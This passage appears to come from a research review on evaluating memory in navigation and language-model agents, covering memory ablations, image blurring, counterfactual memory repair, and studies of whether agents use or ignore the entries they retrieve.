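| Correct entry misread or ignored | Helmet placed on the wrong chair | Everything the model received, and its answer |

*Industrial ReMEmbR* (2026) stores embeddings instead of captions written in advance, and the model can generate its own question about any memory it retrieves. The system can therefore find a detail that nobody anticipated, provided the search returns the right memory. The descriptions exist only while the system is answering, so the experimenter has to log them then.

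The robot tests also give a rough idea of how much depends on the model. With the image network SigLIP, the best-matching frame was correct for only 9 of the 21 questions, but a RAVEN agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded in 97.1 per cent of trials, so it must have made good use of lower-ranked frames and repeated searches. With another image network, QQMM-v2, the best match was correct for 14 questions, but an agent using the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded in only 30.0 per cent of trials. It would have done better by accepting the first result of a search on the user's own question. Qwen3-VL-32B wrote its own queries and saw only one frame per search, so bad queries may explain some of the failures. Checking the logs for how often the right frame came back could separate bad queries from poor use of the retrieved frames.

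### Removing and damaging memories

The text in an agent's memory may be easy to read but contribute little to its performance, so an inspector who reads only the text can miss most of what the agent needs. *VLingNav* (2026) describes an agent that stores both images and text. In a search for objects, it succeeded in 50.1 per cent of episodes with both, 45.2 per cent with images only, 18.8 per cent with text only and 15.4 per cent with neither.

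Written memories had a larger effect in *What Should a Navigator Remember?*. Replacing the agent's written reports with its eight most recent images cut the success rate from 26.3 to 19.0 per cent. With the images, the agent took longer routes and came near the goal more often, but it stopped there less often. The reports evidently helped it recognise that it had reached the goal.

How much removing part of the memory lowers performance also depends on the model that reads it. *Mem4Nav* (2025) reports that in city navigation, removing a graph of landmarks reduced task completion by 9.6 points for an agent assembled from separate modules, but by only 1.8 for one that relies on a language model. The language model could partly work out the missing information from visible landmarks.

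If the memory comes from an earlier episode, the agent must also work out where it is on the old map. When *Mem-X* (2026) removed this step, the agent performed about as well as one that remembers only the current episode. An agent can retrieve the right object and still not know which way to go, so the log should include its estimated position on the old map.

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, blurred a share of the images in the memories of four trained agents, starting with the oldest, and let the agents navigate. Each agent's memory is a sample of its past images, which it receives along with the instruction.

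| Agent | No blurring | 50% of images blurred | 90% of images blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 56.0% | 50.0% | 35.8% |
| DualVLN | 48.5% | 44.0% | 21.6% |
| AwareVLN | 58.2% | 49.3% | 15.7% |
| NaVILA | 50.0% | 48.5% | 14.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 134 episodes, which would give each a standard error of about 4 points. Some of the losses at 50 per cent could therefore be chance, but those at 90 per cent are too large to be chance.

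Makowski and colleagues also moved the agents along the correct route and measured how much blurring changed their next predicted movements. These changes did not match the drops in success rate. CorrectNav's predictions changed substantially, but its success rate fell the least. AwareVLN's success rate fell the most, by 42.5 points, although its predictions changed less than NaVILA's. The agents evidently differ in how well they recover from a changed movement, so an experimenter who measured only the next action would have ranked them wrongly.

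Blurring removes information without adding false information. The experimenter could test whether the agents would follow a false memory by replacing the old images with sharp ones from another building.

### Replacing a wrong memory with the right one

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, instead repaired the memories of three navigation agents in a simulator. They used a language model to score how well each agent's description of the past matched a list of what it should have seen along the way. If the description was wrong at some step of a failed episode, they replaced it with the correct list and reran the rest of the episode. They did the same for errors of perception, planning and decision. An error counted as a cause if correcting it turned failure into success, and they attributed the failure to the earliest such error.

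In one case, an agent was told to walk to another bedroom. It reached one but had lost its record of starting in the first bedroom, so it left and failed. An inspector who read the agent's description of the past at the moment it arrived would have seen the omission. Rerunning the episode with the correct description tests whether the omission mattered.

Substituting the correct output repaired between 81.3 and 83.6 per cent of the failures blamed on memory, depending on the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues had blamed memory only where such a substitution had already worked. The substituted list also came from a separate image-labelling model, so it may have corrected what the agent had misperceived as well as what it had forgotten.

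### Whether the model follows what it retrieves

The clearest measurements of ignored memories come from studies of language-model agents that don't navigate. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents on office tasks such as issuing refunds. An early episode establishes a fact, such as an agreed amount, a later episode changes it, and the final episode requires the latest value. Agents without a memory never succeeded, so the memory was the only source for the facts.

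With a memory searched by embeddings, the retrieved text included the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30 of them. The experimenters call the remaining 45 per cent the ignore rate. This figure is slightly too high because their program sometimes missed a value that the agent had written in a different format. "Ignored" can also be misleading, since the search often returned the old and new values together without showing which was later, and an agent that used the old value was following its memory but using the wrong entry. A robot with two entries for one door, "open" and "shut", would face the same problem.

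*Mem2ActBench* (2026) separates failures to retrieve evidence from failures to use it in a similar setting. With stronger memory systems, a larger share of the errors came from evidence that the agent retrieved but didn't use, although missing evidence remained the most common cause. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares the model's answers with and without the retrieved entries, and counts an entry as ignored if the answer stays the same. That test needs tasks like Mishra and Mishra's, because a model that already knows the answer will give the same answer with or without the entries.

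Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, changed the content of memories instead of only removing them. Their agents used full records of earlier successful attempts, short lessons drawn from past attempts, or both. The tasks were mostly web use, mathematics and question answering, but included a household game. The researchers emptied the entries, shuffled the steps of the records, garbled the lessons, or substituted material from unrelated tasks.

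Damaging the full records usually lowered success considerably, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. In a system that stored only lessons, removing them reduced success, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols had hardly any effect. The agents seem to have benefited from a block of text in that position, regardless of its content. These comparisons rely mainly on success rates, so they could miss changes in behaviour that led to the same result.

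Models can also rely too heavily on a stored entry. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) altered an agent's plan just after the agent wrote it. The agent had not yet gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan, and it followed the altered version to the end. Later in a task, the conversation history can reveal that an entry is false, unless the agent has deleted that history to save space. HAM-VLN's planner receives past images from only one waypoint, so it has little to check older notes against.

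Repeatedly rewriting a note can introduce errors even when nobody tampers with it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that keeping the original episodes is more reliable than having a model continually condense them. An inspector should therefore save every version of a note, since the latest one may not show when an error was introduced.

HAM-VLN's failure notes resemble the short lessons that Zhao and colleagues' agents mostly disregarded. Removing the notes made the routes less efficient, but removing any text that prompts the planner to reconsider its route might have done the same. Replacing each note with one of similar length from another building would test whether their content matters. If efficiency didn't fall, the planner would not be relying on that content.
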